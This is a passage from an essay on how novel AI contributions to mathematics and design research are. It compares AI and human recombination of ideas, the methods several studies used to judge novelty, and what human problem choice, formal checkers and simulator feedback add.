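In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI says results like the unit distance proof show that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. But language models have had extensive training in proving theorems, so this proof is better evidence that AI can find a new path than that it can adapt to a new kind of task.

### How much human research is recombination?

If most human research also recombines old ideas, then finding that AI systems do so doesn't distinguish them from human researchers. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in a 1946 paper, where he also asked for the smallest number of different distances that *n* points can have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz came very close to settling this second question in 2010. They started from a reformulation by György Elekes and Micha Sharir, used some nineteenth-century geometry, and added a new way of dividing up space with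 polynomials. Mathematicians regard their work as a great advance, although most of its ingredients were old.

In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined which pairs of journals were cited together in 17.9 million scientific papers. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. This fits the idea that good research is largely recombination. However, references are a crude guide to a paper's method, since a paper can cite familiar work and still contain a new idea.

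A fair comparison has to judge people and machines in the same way. Only two of the four studies of novelty did so:

| Study | How the researchers judged novelty | Did they judge people in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Number of modules that differ from the nearest human method | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings by Gemma 4 31B | No |
| Bhushan and colleagues | Ratings by GPT-5 against similar human solutions | Yes |
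| Earle and colleagues | Distances between pictures and between captions | Yes |

In the two studies that included people, GPT-5's solutions were more novel than those of medal winners, but a single model's pictures were less varied than those of Picbreeder's users. The difference between these results may come from the people as much as from the AI systems, since competitors have reasons to imitate each other that people breeding pictures for fun do not.

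Yang and colleagues built the modules from the human methods, so every human method fits them automatically. They could make the comparison fair by building the modules only from methods published before, say, 2024, and then measuring both later human methods and the agents' methods against them. If 95% of the choices in the later human methods were also old, the agents' figure would look normal, but if only 70% were, the agents would have a real shortcoming.

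Expert judges could do something similar for proofs. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty referees graded 39 AI solutions to problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. The review was double-blind, and the referees considered novelty as well as correctness. If the organisers mixed in proofs by people, the referees would have to judge the human and AI proofs without knowing which was which.

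In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi apply their stricter standard, which nearly everyone would fail, to a formula in theoretical physics. GPT-5.2 derived the formula by simplifying several expressions, spotting a pattern and proposing a general rule. They accept the formula as new but class the work as extending known examples, which would also describe most human physics.

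### What people, checkers and search loops contribute

People chose the problems in all these cases, and choosing well can be a large part of research. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. In August 2026, before the October release, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten long-standing problems. The company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) says each result came with a formal proof. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work on it.

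There is some support for this. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and nobody has yet published a like-for-like comparison. Even if he is right, the second attempt had an advantage because it covered only problems that another model had just solved, which were therefore known to be within reach. Astra had no such help with Epoch's list, which Bloom drew up before anyone had solved any of the problems.

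Choosing the problem sets the goal but leaves the path open, whereas other help can supply part of the path. AlphaEvolve's users write a starting program, and a good one may already contain most of the method. Epoch gave its models Lean, ordinary mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Such a library contains many methods, though human mathematicians use libraries too. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither access to the papers nor the more elaborate agent software improved accuracy.

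A checker lets a system make many bad guesses and keep the good ones, although it doesn't suggest a method itself. This matters a good deal, as it did when AlphaGo's search picked out move 37. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for AI, warns in eWeek's report that cancer research and most real-world decisions lack the right-or-wrong feedback and endless opportunities for practice that mathematics provides.

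ArchEval measured how much such feedback helps. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents a ready-made loop for testing designs, all four matched or beat the standard designs on average. Without any simulator, three of the four reached only 0.45 to 0.72 times the standard performance, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.21 times.

In the setting between these two, the agents had the simulator's code but had to set up their own experiments. On some tasks, GPT-5.5 did better there than with the ready-made loop that people had built. For one chip design, it only matched the standard with that loop, but when given the code instead, it wrote its own program to generate and test many configurations and found a design that scored 18.75 times the standard. Searching through configurations is an old technique, but here the agent built the search loop itself.
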